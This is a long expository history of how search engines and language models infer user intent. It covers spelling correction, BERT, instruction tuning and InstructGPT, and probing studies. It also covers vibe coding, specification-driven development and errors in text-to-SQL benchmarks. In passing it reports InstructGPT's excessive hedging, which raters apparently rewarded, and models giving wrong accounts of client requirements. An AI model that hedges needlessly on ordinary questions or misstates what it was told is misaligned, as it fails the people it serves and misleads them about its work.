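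BERT, a language model that Google added to search in 2019, processes each word together with the words before and after it. Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before* gives the example "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa", where the user wants to know whether a Brazilian needs a visa for the United States. Google had previously returned pages about Americans going to Brazil, because its systems missed the importance of "to". Pages about either journey would mention both countries, travellers and visas, so the main keywords could not distinguish them. With BERT, Google could return a page about Brazilians going to the United States.

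Google had made a similar mistake with a query about parking on a hill with no curb. It gave too much weight to "curb", ignored "no", and returned instructions for parking on a hill with a curb. A user could have spotted that error quickly, but someone skimming a page about visas might have missed that it described the opposite trip.

At first BERT affected one in ten US searches in English, and by 2022 it played a role in almost every English query. These figures measure how widely Google used BERT, not how often it improved the results. Google chose the examples, though it did include a failure. When someone asked "what state is south of Nebraska", BERT's best guess was a community called South Nebraska.

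### From "Did you mean" to verbatim search

When Google's early search engine found no matches for a query, it changed the spelling and searched again without telling the user. In 2002, Danny Sullivan, a journalist who covered search engines, asked Google to stop. Search Engine Land's *Disclosing When Queries Are Autocorrected* gives his reasons and reports that Google eventually stopped. Sullivan did not object to automatic changes as long as the engine showed what it had searched for. Yahoo had a note at the bottom of the page that told users what it had searched for and how to get an exact match.

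Yahoo's note helped William Atchison, a website owner, find out why he had disappeared from its results. An automatic spelling change had sent people who searched for him elsewhere. The change delayed each searcher by a few seconds and took visitors away from Atchison, so a wrong guess in search could harm someone other than the searcher.

Google's "Did you mean" link left the choice to the user. But Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Enhanced "Did You Mean" Now Default* (2009) says people ignored the link even though it was red. Google then began putting two results for the suggested spelling above the results for what the user had typed.

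In April 2010 Google extended automatic correction to 31 languages, so that someone who typed "aiprt" would go straight to results for "airport". Google said in *Search with fewer keystrokes and better spelling* (2010) that the aim was to save an unnecessary click, and that it corrected queries only when it was highly confident. It told users about the change with the words "Showing results for" (Google 2012). Google later described its spelling system as an arrangement much like Horvitz's two thresholds. It asked "did you mean" when it was pretty sure, and corrected the query when it was very confident, always with a link back to the original spelling.

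Users lost another form of control in autumn 2011, when Google removed the plus operator, which had told the engine to search for exactly the word that followed it. Anderson (2011), in *Search using your terms, verbatim*, explained that people used it in less than 0.5% of searches, and incorrectly two thirds of the time. Google wanted them to use quotation marks instead. Search Engine Land's *Google Removes The + Search Command* criticized Google for removing a widely taught command without notice, and suggested that the real reason was the name of its new social network, Google+.

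Google's figures support replacing the plus sign with something clearer, but they also imply that up to about 1.7 million of every billion searches would have used it correctly. These users had already stated what they wanted, so there was nothing to gain by guessing what they meant.

After many requests, Google introduced verbatim search on 15 November 2011. It turned off spelling correction, personalization, synonyms, related terms and variations such as "running" for "run", and it stopped the engine from treating some words as optional. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Literally Replaces + Operator With Verbatim Tool*, Google's Matt Cutts acknowledged that losing the plus sign had made many people sad. Verbatim search let them search literally again, but they had to find it under "More search tools", and it applied to the whole query. They had to use quotation marks if they wanted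 one exact word and help with the rest.

Quotation marks had limits too. Google's *How we're improving search results when you use quotes* explains that they don't restrict the local results shown with a map. They may also match text not visible on the page, and Google treats some punctuation as spaces. Google recommended trying ordinary language first, because operators were often no longer necessary and an exact search could miss useful pages with slightly different wording. This is probably good advice for most searches, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a particular error message appears anywhere on the web.

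Google was still adjusting the link back to a user's original query in October 2024, when it tested the word "revert" in place of "search instead for" (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Search Testing Revert In Place Of Search Instead For*, 2024).

### One question, many searches

In 2025 Google introduced AI Mode, which writes an answer to a question and lets the user ask follow-ups. It relies on *query fan-out*, in which a language model breaks the question into subtopics and runs many searches in the background. According to Search Engine Journal's *Query Fan-Out Technique in AI Mode*, Google also uses fan-out for Deep Search and for some AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with ordinary results. Fan-out can draw on Google's shopping and finance data as well as web pages.

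Google's *Introducing AI Mode in Australia* gives the example of someone who wants a table comparing the taste, ease of use and equipment of different coffee brewing methods. With ordinary searches, the user would look for a list of methods, read about each one and put the table together. With fan-out, the system decides which methods to include and what to search for.

Having the system run the searches saves a lot of work, but it makes the system's interpretation harder to check. A corrected spelling changes one or two words, which the user can see and reverse. If the background searches leave out Turkish coffee, the finished table may still look complete, and a user who has never heard of Turkish coffee has no reason to ask about it. The system can also make mistakes when it divides up the question, chooses pages, or summarizes them. Users may catch a bad summary by checking the sources,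 but they won't necessarily notice a search that the system never ran.

Early testers typed queries nearly three times as long as traditional ones, according to Google. Longer queries can make guessing easier, as "1991" helped to identify the Gulf War, and they let users state conditions they would once have left out. But longer queries aren't evidence that the answers were right. Users can also steer the answer with a follow-up question. In Google's example, the user asks for the best grind size for each method. If the table left out Turkish coffee, a follow-up answer that covers only the methods in the table will omit it too.

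## Why large language models could infer intent where rules had failed, 2018 to 2026

Search logs show what people typed and which results they chose. Ordinary writing contains much more evidence of what people want, because it includes their reasons, the replies they got, and their complaints about being misunderstood. A *pretrained language model* is a neural network that learns from a very large collection of such writing before anyone trains it to assist users. It learns by predicting each *token*, a word or part of a word, from the text before it.

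Training a network to predict the next token rewards it for keeping track of people's aims, as two unfinished messages show. One is "The final report is ready, so you can delete the old", and the other is "My laptop is almost full, so you can delete the old". The last six words are the same, but the first writer will probably continue with "drafts" and the second with something like "photos". Suppose a network using only those six words gives "drafts" a 5% chance in the first message, and one using the whole message gives it 40%. Training penalizes a prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. If that token is "drafts", the penalty in base 2 is 4.3 for the first network and 1.3 for the second. The training process then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the penalty, without anyone having to label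 what the writer wanted.

By learning to predict text, the network therefore picks up rough versions of both parts of the ranking rule. It learns what people usually want, which serves as a prior, and how people who want a given thing tend to ask for it.

*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) credits Radford and colleagues (2019) with an influential version of the idea that language models learn tasks by predicting text. For example, a model trained to predict text from web forums may learn to answer questions because answers follow questions there. The paper suggests that some of this learning may be more direct, because many websites list trivia questions with their answers, which is the data a researcher would collect to train a question-answering program.

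The largest models of this type grew from about 100 million parameters in 2018 to 17 billion in early 2020. That year OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### What changed for the old problems

Hand-written systems had trouble with wording, common sense, new subjects, context and typing errors. PLANES, for instance, could interpret "between May 16 and 17" but not "on May 16 and 17". A large language model is trained on a large collection of writing, which contains both phrases in contexts that show they mean much the same. The model also has no list of acceptable sentences, so it responds to any input. This eliminates rejections but not misinterpretations, which had been the larger problem with PLANES.

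Cyc's builders had tried to write down common sense by hand because people rarely state it. But stories and instructions often make sense only to a reader who has common sense, so a network that has learned it predicts their text better.

Adapting a database interface to a new subject could take a month. With a language model, users can explain the subject in the *prompt*, the text they give the model. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) report in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that GPT-3 could use an unfamiliar word in a sentence after a single definition.

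The prompt also supplies context. CHAT-80's users had to make every question complete, but GPT-3 could base a prediction on about 2,000 preceding tokens, including any earlier questions. It had no access to anything outside them. To delete the right drafts, a model would still need a list of the files and some indication of why the user considered the drafts old.

People make many typing errors online, usually among other words that show what they meant. A model that can work out the intended words predicts the rest of the text better. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on harder versions of this problem, such as unscrambling words and removing random symbols from them. Larger models learned more from examples of how to do it. Unlike DWIM, a language model usually responds to what it infers the user meant without printing a message about the correction.

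### Giving GPT-3 examples

Before GPT-3, researchers usually adapted a pretrained model to a task by *fine-tuning*, which means training it further on thousands of examples of that task. Brown and colleagues put a few examples in the prompt instead. If a prompt contains three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word, the most likely continuation is the French translation of the fourth word. The model's parameters don't change, and the next user can give it a different task.

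They compared prompts with only an instruction (zero-shot), with one example (one-shot), and with as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot):

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, trivia questions (% correct) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| CoQA, questions in a conversation (F1 score) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |

An example helps partly because an instruction can leave so much unstated. Brown and colleagues pointed out that even a person asked for a table of world records for the 200-metre dash may not know what to include. They did not settle whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the examples in the prompt or recognized tasks it had encountered in training. Recognizing a task would be a way of inferring intent, since the examples would show which of many familiar tasks the user had in mind.

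People who simply asked for something often got poor results. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a French prompt asks for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more story assignments. This was a reasonable prediction, because a sentence like that could easily come from a list of writing exercises. GPT-3 had inferred what kind of document the prompt belonged to, but the user wanted a story.

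### Training on tasks phrased as instructions

*Instruction tuning* trains a pretrained model further on instructions and good responses, or on people's judgments of its responses. Wei, Bosma and colleagues tried it at Google on a model with 137 billion parameters in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). They took 62 existing datasets and wrote ten templates for each, most of which described the task in different words. They then sorted the datasets into 12 types of task and tested each tuned model on a type left out of its tuning. The model tested on translation, for example, had been tuned on no translation tasks.

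The tuned model, FLAN, outperformed zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when the researchers used whichever wording had done best in a preliminary test. To find out whether the instructions mattered, they also tuned models on the same data with no instructions, or with only the name of the task and dataset. Both versions did substantially worse on new tasks, so practice on many tasks did not fully explain the gain.

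FLAN's tuning improved results on only three of seven tasks that mostly amounted to finishing a sentence, presumably because the original model already did what the user wanted by predicting text. In models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, tuning made performance on new tasks worse. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning roughly 40 tasks had used up the smaller models' capacity.

Size can't be the whole explanation, because T0, the model that Webson and colleagues tuned, improved on new tasks with only 11 billion parameters. It matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets at about a sixteenth of the size. T0 also used a different kind of network, so the two projects are hard to compare. Volunteers wrote T0's prompts and were encouraged to vary the style. When the researchers tuned with more prompts per dataset, the typical result on new tasks improved and depended less on the wording.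 So tuning, not just pretraining, produced some of the tolerance of wording that users now take for granted.

### InstructGPT and the people who guessed for it

FLAN and T0 learned from tasks that researchers had collected, many of which had answers that were easy to score. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used requests from the company's customers. They wanted a model to act according to the user's intention, including explicit intentions, such as getting an instruction followed, and implicit ones, such as getting a truthful answer. They turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three stages:

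1. About 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' responses to the same prompt. From rankings on 33,000 prompts, a second network, the *reward model*, learned to score responses the way the contractors would.
3. The tuned GPT-3 responded to 31,000 more prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to earn higher scores. A penalty kept it from straying too far from the model produced in the first stage.

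The reward model treats the difference between two scores as a prediction of which response a contractor would prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If response A scores one point higher than the other response, there is a 73% chance that the contractor prefers A. If it scores two points higher, the chance is 88%. The score therefore estimates a contractor's opinion of how well a response does what the user wanted.

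The contractors, too, had to guess what the writer of each prompt wanted, and the researchers acknowledged that these guesses might differ from the writer's actual intent. Contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. They could skip a prompt if the task was very unclear, which probably removed many of the cases where the best response would have been to ask a question.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many. Most of these judges had also supplied the training data, but a separate group who had supplied none had similar preferences. (Neither group consisted of the customers who had written the prompts.)

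InstructGPT also beat versions of GPT-3 that the researchers had tuned on the FLAN and T0 datasets, in 78% and 79% of comparisons respectively. Those versions had been trained to follow instructions, but many of their training examples were classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

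Its mistakes show what the contractors had and hadn't taught it. When a prompt asked why it was important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues thought the training data contained too few questions with false premises. When another asked what would happen if someone fired a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict it accurately. The researchers suspected that the contractors, whom they had told to reward humility, had rewarded too much hedging. (GPT-3's own answer was that a pumpkin is a strong magnet.)

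### Whether tuning creates the ability or brings it out

InstructGPT wrote a story in French about a frog, although more than 96% of its tuning data was in English. It could also answer questions about computer code, which was rare in that data. This suggests that tuning drew on abilities GPT-3 already had. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says that tuning "unlocks" such abilities, citing the fact that it used less than 2% of the computing and data that pretraining did.

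*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) stated a strong version of this view, the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which format to use with people. They tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses. Judges rated its responses at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The model could hold a conversation even though none of the 1,000 examples was one, and adding 30 conversations to the training data made it much better at this.

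That comparison can't settle the matter, because GPT-4 differed from LIMA in both pretraining and tuning. Critics of the hypothesis have also found that performance on many tasks keeps rising with more tuning, which is hard to explain if tuning affects only the format.

Part of the disagreement was about what "superficial" meant. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) proposed measuring the length of the shortest program that would get a model to a certain score on a task. The length includes any examples or extra parameters, but not the model itself. If a short program is enough, most of the necessary information was already in the model.

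Such programs can be very short. One of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the pretrained model Olmo3 32B's score on school mathematics problems to 72.2%. Without such a program, none of the three pretrained models in the study scored above 29.6%.

The researchers also compared different stages of Olmo3 7B on a test of following instructions. Before training, with random parameters, the best score they could get was 26.6%. After pretraining it was 68.5%, but reaching that score took a program of about 3 megabytes. After tuning, making the program longer than about a kilobyte hardly changed the score. In their account, tuning makes it easy to reach the good performance that pretraining has already made possible.

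This fits most of the evidence, but "brings it out" is too simple. The tuned models had been trained on training data for both tests, which may explain part of the change. Tuning also raised the best score that a smaller model, SmolLM3, could reach on the same instruction-following test, from 49.6% to 70.5%. No one can calculate the length of the shortest possible program, so the researchers could report only the shortest they found.

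Tuning can also make an ability harder to reach. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six models' answers, before and after tuning, with information in their internal states, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Simple classifiers could use those numbers to tell whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The models' answers reflected little of this information, and on average tuning made the answers worse. But when asked whether a negated statement was true, several untuned models answered badly despite having the information, and tuning fixed their answers.

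### Praise or criticism for a birdhouse

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, looked for the same kind of gap in how models handle intent. People who share something they have made may want recognition or criticism. In Kwon's test messages, someone presents one of 60 objects, such as a birdhouse, in the same words for both intents. Only an earlier sentence differs, in which the writer either says they are proud of the object and don't usually share what they make, or asks for bluntness.

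Kwon trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to identify the intent from a model's internal state just before it replied. The probe learned from messages that used seven of the eight pairs of opening phrases and was tested on messages that used the eighth, so it could not succeed just by memorizing words. A classifier that only counted words scored 48% on this test, no better than chance. The probe's accuracy was 100% in all six tuned models and 99% in the two pretrained versions that Kwon tested. This fits Jacob Andreas's 2022 conjecture that a network trained to predict text comes to represent the agent that produced the text.

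In these messages, the writers more or less say what they want, so the probe might only show that the models carried the meaning of one sentence into the next. Kwon therefore tested messages that only implied the intent, for example by mentioning that the object was a birthday present for the writer's mother or was going into the writer's portfolio. The probe identified the intent 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 65% for a method that counted words.

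The replies were less impressive. When people wanted recognition, three of the six models withheld criticism only 57% to 65% of the time, and otherwise gave feedback nobody had requested. The other three withheld it 82% to 93% of the time. The weaker models seem to have had what they needed to rank the two intents correctly, but to have gone wrong at another of the three steps in interpreting a request, deciding what to do.

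Kwon could change that decision by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal state while the model was writing. In Qwen2.5-3B, this raised the rate from 65% to 98%. Telling the model explicitly what the person wanted raised it to 93%, but telling it to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered it to 45%, apparently because the model treated this as encouragement to help. In one model, the added pattern also reduced how often people who had asked for criticism got feedback, from 77% to 7%.

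The six models had between 3 billion and 14 billion parameters, and Kwon wrote the test messages. The main results concern only one contrast. On another, between wanting sympathy and wanting a solution to a problem, the probe did worse, and adding the learned pattern had no more effect than adding a random one. Unrequested feedback also doesn't always go against a person's intent, since someone who is proud of a birdhouse may still want to hear that the roof is loose.

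### How much of a response depends on intent

Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, needed only a model's responses. They reasoned that a model that grasps what users want should respond differently when the intent changes, and in the same way when only the phrasing does. Their method measures how much the responses vary and divides the variance into three shares:

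- The intent share is due to differences in what the user wants.
- The phrasing share is due to different ways of asking for the same thing.
- The residual share is the variation among responses to exactly the same prompt.

Suppose that people ask how many minutes it takes to walk 5 km or 10 km. There are two phrasings of each question, and a model answers each prompt twice:

| Distance | Phrasing | Responses | Mean |
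|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | "How long does it take to walk it?" | 50, 70 | 60 |
| 5 km | "When would I get there on foot?" | 60, 80 | 70 |
| 10 km | "How long does it take to walk it?" | 100, 120 | 110 |
| 10 km | "When would I get there on foot?" | 110, 130 | 120 |

The average is 65 minutes for 5 km and 115 for 10 km. Each is 25 minutes from the overall average of 90, so the variance due to intent is 25², or 625. For each distance, the two phrasings differ from their average by 5 minutes, which adds 5², or 25. Individual responses differ from the average for their prompt by 10 minutes, which adds 10², or 100. The total variance is 750, of which about 83% is due to intent, 3% to phrasing, and 13% to neither.

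The actual study used questions that called for a numerical estimate, in areas such as transport, health and personal finance. Kunievsky and Evans produced different phrasings by translating each question through several languages and back into English. They collected nearly 1.8 million responses from five models:

| Models | Approximate intent share |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B | 20% |
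| Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B | 50% |

In the two small Llama models, most of the variation was residual. Some residual variation is reasonable for questions without an exact answer, and it shrank when the researchers made the models' choice of words less random. The larger models responded more to intent but also more to phrasing. The Gemma model with 12 billion parameters did about as well as the Llama model with 70 billion, so size was not decisive.

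A model can have a high intent share and still give wrong answers. If it always answered that walking 5 km takes 10 minutes and walking 10 km takes 20, its intent share would be 100%. The measure also counts every effect of phrasing as a fault, although phrasing can be evidence of what someone wants. A person who uses technical terms, for example, may want a more precise estimate. Kunievsky and Evans still had good reason to worry about the effects of phrasing, because if a model responds to style instead of purpose, people who write in a dialect or a second language may get worse answers to the same question.

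Neither study included a frontier model of late 2026, and these figures are weak evidence about such models, which are far more capable. Kwon's method requires access to a model's internal states, which the developers of frontier models do not give outsiders, but Kunievsky and Evans's method would work on any model that answers questions.

Consistency alone would be a poor substitute for intent share. According to *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people gave the same answer to differently worded versions of a question about 85% of the time. One model did so about 90% of the time, and eight others always did. A program that ignored the question and always printed "yes" would be as consistent as those eight, but its intent share would be zero.

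## Programming and querying in English with language models, 2021 to 2026

Writing code is a stricter test of whether a model has worked out what someone wants than answering a question in English. A person reading an answer can allow for mistakes in it, but a computer runs a program as written. Using models to turn English into code also reopens the dispute among Sammet, Hill and Dijkstra over whether people should program in English.

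The first popular tools had little bearing on that dispute, because their users still wrote code. Copilot, which GitHub launched in 2021, suggested how to finish what a programmer had started. A programmer could type a comment such as "average of the positive numbers", and the model would propose the lines most likely to follow. The programmer could then read them and accept or ignore them.

In January 2023 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted that "the hottest new programming language is English". Marcus was sceptical in *The hottest new programming language is English! Or maybe not*, recalling that people had long dreamed of programming in English. Haldar took the idea more literally in *LLMs are compilers*. On this view, a model translates English into a programming language, much as a compiler translates a programming language into machine instructions.

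A compiler follows fixed rules, so the same line of code always means the same thing. But when Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, used a language model to generate code several times from one written description, the results differed (*Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, 2025). Böckeler had to make the description more and more specific to get more repeatable results.

Karpathy went further in February 2025 with *vibe coding*, in which he told a model what to build and forgot "that the code even exists". He accepted every change without reading it and pasted error messages back without comment. If the model couldn't fix a bug, he asked for random changes until the bug went away. He called this "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

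*Vibe Coding* (2026), on Martin Fowler's website, uses the term only for programming without ever looking at the code. By May 2026, many professionals let models write all their code but still reviewed it, which the article calls "agentic programming". Vibe coding is closer to what Sammet wanted, since it requires no programming skill. The article recommends it mainly for disposable software with few users, because someone who only tries out the program may miss errors and security holes.

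### What models can build from an incomplete request

By late 2026 the best models could complete most of a set of jobs for which clients had paid freelancers thousands of dollars. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 100 software projects, each worth at least $4,000, from the freelance marketplace Upwork. The tested model received an incomplete request and questioned a second model, which played the client and had the full requirements. The tested model then had to build the software without further help, and succeeded only if the software passed every test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 67 of the 100 projects, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 63.

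Li and colleagues also tested two weaker models with different amounts of information:

| Model | No questions allowed | After questions | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The first column probably exaggerates the harm done by guessing. The tests ran each program in a particular way and required particular outputs, and a model that couldn't ask had only partial information about these details. A human client might have been happy with a program that failed such a test. The second column may overstate how well the models handle missing information, because their instructions told them to ask about important details and a supervising model corrected the client's replies. The last column shows that the models had difficulties besides interpretation, since even when nothing was missing, Luna failed a quarter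 of the projects and the other model failed more.

The models did not always use the client's answers correctly. Depending on the model, they later gave wrong explanations for between 2.8% and 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully disclosed.

Other experiments removed information from existing tests. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removed details from requests for changes to existing software, and found that letting models ask the user questions improved performance by up to 74%. *ClarEval* (2026) started from HumanEval, a 2021 collection of short programming problems, and removed the goal or a necessary condition, or made a term ambiguous. The eleven agents it tested had particular trouble with ambiguous terms. This makes sense because an ambiguous term is less obvious than a missing goal, and a model can still act on it. *ClarEval* argues that benchmarks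 that score only the finished code encourage agents to guess.

### The return of the written specification

A request typed into a chat has another weakness, which is that other people and later agents may never see it. In *specification-driven development*, a person or an agent first writes down what the software should do, usually in ordinary English, and an agent then works from that document. Brooker, in *Kiro and the future of AI spec-driven software development*, presents the practice as a successor to the first high-level programming languages and names Sammet among their pioneers. (Brooker works for Amazon, which sells Kiro, a tool for this purpose.)

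Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, found 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public code repositories, almost all of them begun in 2025 or 2026. They also interviewed 21 practitioners and analysed Reddit discussions. Some practitioners said that drafting a specification with an agent showed them what they had not yet decided. The agent asked questions, and its draft showed how it had interpreted their answers.

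The makers of these tools mostly want a specification to say what the software should do and leave the method to a separate document, but 77.6% of specifications in a sample of active projects included implementation details. Such details go out of date whenever someone reorganizes the code, even if the program behaves the same. The code can also fail to match the specification when it is first written. If the specification sets a session limit of 30 minutes and the agent writes 60, the agent has made a mistake. But the specification is wrong if a programmer later changes the limit in the code to 60 on purpose. An automatic check can detect the mismatch but can't determine whether to change the code or the specification.

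Specifications also take time to read. When Böckeler asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced four "user stories" with 16 conditions for accepting the work. Another tool produced so many repetitive documents that Böckeler would rather have reviewed code. Most of the tool users Agarwal and colleagues interviewed read specifications only in part or had other agents review them. One team reported on Reddit that the method took about twice as long as direct prompting and that they "couldn't prove it improved the code".

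Some people also leave most of the specification to an agent. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) examined student projects and found 27 prompts that told an agent to write one. The median prompt had 120 words, and the shortest was "you can write the spec". Only 39% of the lines that students and agents added came from changes linked to an existing specification, so much of the code may have been written without one.

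### Two right answers about Fresno

Database queries can be tested more exactly than whole programs. A typical test of *text-to-SQL*, the translation of questions into SQL, consists of a question, a database and a reference query. A computer runs the model's query and checks whether it returns the same result as the reference query. Spider 2.0-Snow contains 547 questions about business databases, some with more than 1,000 columns. The best system on the leaderboard in XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* (2025) scores 90.3%, compared with 13.0% for a simple agent using a November 2024 GPT-4o model.

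Many of the reference queries are wrong, however. Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, had an AI agent look for errors and human experts decide which were real. They found errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) from BIRD Mini-Dev, another widely used benchmark. For Spider 2.0-Snow the figure was 76 of the 121 examples with public reference queries (62.8%). They sorted the errors into four patterns, and one example could have several:

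| Pattern | An example | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't match the question | The question excludes the end values of a range, but the query includes them | 77 | 37 |
| The query misinterprets the database | The query for schools also covers school districts | 152 | 44 |
| The specialist knowledge is wrong | The query counts kindergarten pupils in "grades 1 through 12" | 28 | 9 |
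| The question is ambiguous | "Doctor's diagnosis" fits columns in two tables | 78 | 18 |

Only the last pattern is a problem with the question's meaning. Of the examples with errors, 185 in BIRD and 58 in Spider contained only plain mistakes. About 16% of the BIRD examples and 15% of the Spider ones were ambiguous. Seven of the Spider examples were ambiguous because the expected answer had certain quotation marks removed, a change not specified in the question.

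One BIRD question has both kinds of fault. It asks which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. The reference query sorted the times as text, so it would rank an 11-minute lap as faster than a two-minute one, which is wrong under any interpretation of the question. The question also omits the year of the race, an ambiguity that correcting the query can't resolve.

Ding, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AmbiSQL*, give a simpler ambiguous question from BIRD. It asks how many test takers "Fresno schools" had on average, counting only schools that opened in 1980. In California, Fresno is both a city and the county around it, and the database has a column for each. With simplified table and column names, one valid query is:

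```
SELECT AVG(test_takers) FROM schools
WHERE city = 'Fresno'
  AND opened BETWEEN '1980-01-01' AND '1980-12-31'
```

The other is:

```
SELECT AVG(test_takers) FROM schools
WHERE county = 'Fresno'
  AND opened BETWEEN '1980-01-01' AND '1980-12-31'
```

Suppose two schools opened in the county that year, one in the city of Fresno with 100 test takers and one in nearby Clovis with 200. The first query returns 100 because it covers only the school in the city, while the second averages both schools and returns 150. Both queries run without an error message, but a benchmark with one reference answer marks one of them wrong. Ding and colleagues' program uses a language model to look for such ambiguous phrases and offers the user a choice of meanings before it writes any SQL.

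To find out how much the errors mattered, Jin and colleagues checked 100 BIRD examples, corrected 48 of them, and tested 16 systems on the original and corrected versions. The systems' scores changed by −7% to +31% in relative terms. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while the previous leader fell to seventh. In 12 cases, correcting only the reference query changed CHESS's result from wrong to right, and in 11 of these CHESS's query already matched the correction but had been marked wrong.

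The top score of 90.3% on Spider 2.0-Snow is hard to interpret for the same reason. If most of the errors remained, a system could get that score only by reproducing many of them. But the benchmark's maintainers updated its reference queries in October 2025, after Jin and colleagues had taken their copy, so the current version may have fewer errors.

### Whether people notice the mistakes

A wrong guess is less harmful if the user catches it. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave 12 BIRD questions to 20 people who knew SQL. Ten wrote queries by hand, and the other ten used a commercial product that generated SQL with GPT-4o and let them edit it. The people using the product took 31% less time per query but answered 46% correctly, compared with 64% for those writing by hand. Both groups produced similar numbers of correct answers per hour, 4.6 with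 the product and 4.2 without it.

The difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and it shrinks to 14 points without one session in which the product kept timing out. The grading also relied on BIRD's reference answers. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a better one would probably get more queries right. The more lasting concern is that most of the wrong answers gave no sign of being wrong, because the query ran and returned a plausible table. Participants' positive remarks while they worked did not reliably predict whether their answers were right.

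People who can't read code have to rely on a description of it. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find faults in eight analyses by Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model. The researchers gave them plain-English explanations of each analysis, warned them that the AI often made mistakes, and offered bonuses to those who found the most faults. Some flaws that could have led to bad decisions escaped all ten participants.

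Noticing several of these flaws required no technical knowledge. In one task the AI had to estimate how sales would change at prices between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. In a second study with 18 people, Virk and Liu divided the explanations into clear steps, and eight of the nine people who saw that version of the task noticed. When the explanations also listed alternatives for each step, only four of nine noticed. The alternatives seemed to help on some other tasks, but the groups were too small to show why.

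Professional programmers can read AI-generated code, but *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) reports that they tend to avoid reading it when they mainly want to finish a task. In a 2025 survey cited by *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025), 84% of developers used AI tools or planned to, even though more distrusted the output (46%) than trusted it (33%).

Another model can review the code instead, but it needs a description of what the code is for. Without one, it can miss code that follows the wrong rule but looks correct. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes planting one bug in each of five short functions. Claude found textbook bugs, such as a mistake in the rule for leap years, every time. When the bugs broke a particular business's rules, which the reviewers had not been given, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug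 and the model.

### Ambiguity, verbosity and clear thinking

English is as ambiguous as its critics said. Better models can't remove the ambiguity about Fresno, because the question doesn't specify what the user wants. But ambiguity is no longer a good reason to keep people from programming in English. Sammet proposed that the computer ask the user for clarification, and the results from Upwork projects show how much asking can help. Ambiguity is still a problem when the model doesn't notice a second meaning, or when users are in too much of a hurry to answer questions.

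The old complaint about verbosity was that programmers had to write too much. Now a request can be four words long, but the resulting specification may run to many pages, so people write less but have more to read. Böckeler's experience suggests that, for small jobs, the extra reading can outweigh the writing saved. Formal notation is still shorter for some purposes, since describing a line of code exactly can take a paragraph.

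The evidence that formality helps people think is harder to judge. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that specifications may help mainly because people have to state their goals before delegating the work. If so, working in English can also make people decide what they want, at least when the agent asks good questions and they read what it writes. Nobody has yet run the experiment they propose, which would compare giving an agent a specification, writing one but withholding it from the agent, and writing none.

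Formal notation didn't prevent mistakes by BIRD's annotators, who wrote valid SQL that answered the wrong question and that the database ran without reporting an error. But Virk and Liu's participants missed serious flaws when reading familiar words, much as Dijkstra had predicted when he warned that ordinary language hides nonsense. None of these studies tested his point about algebra, that symbols let people reason by following simple rules.

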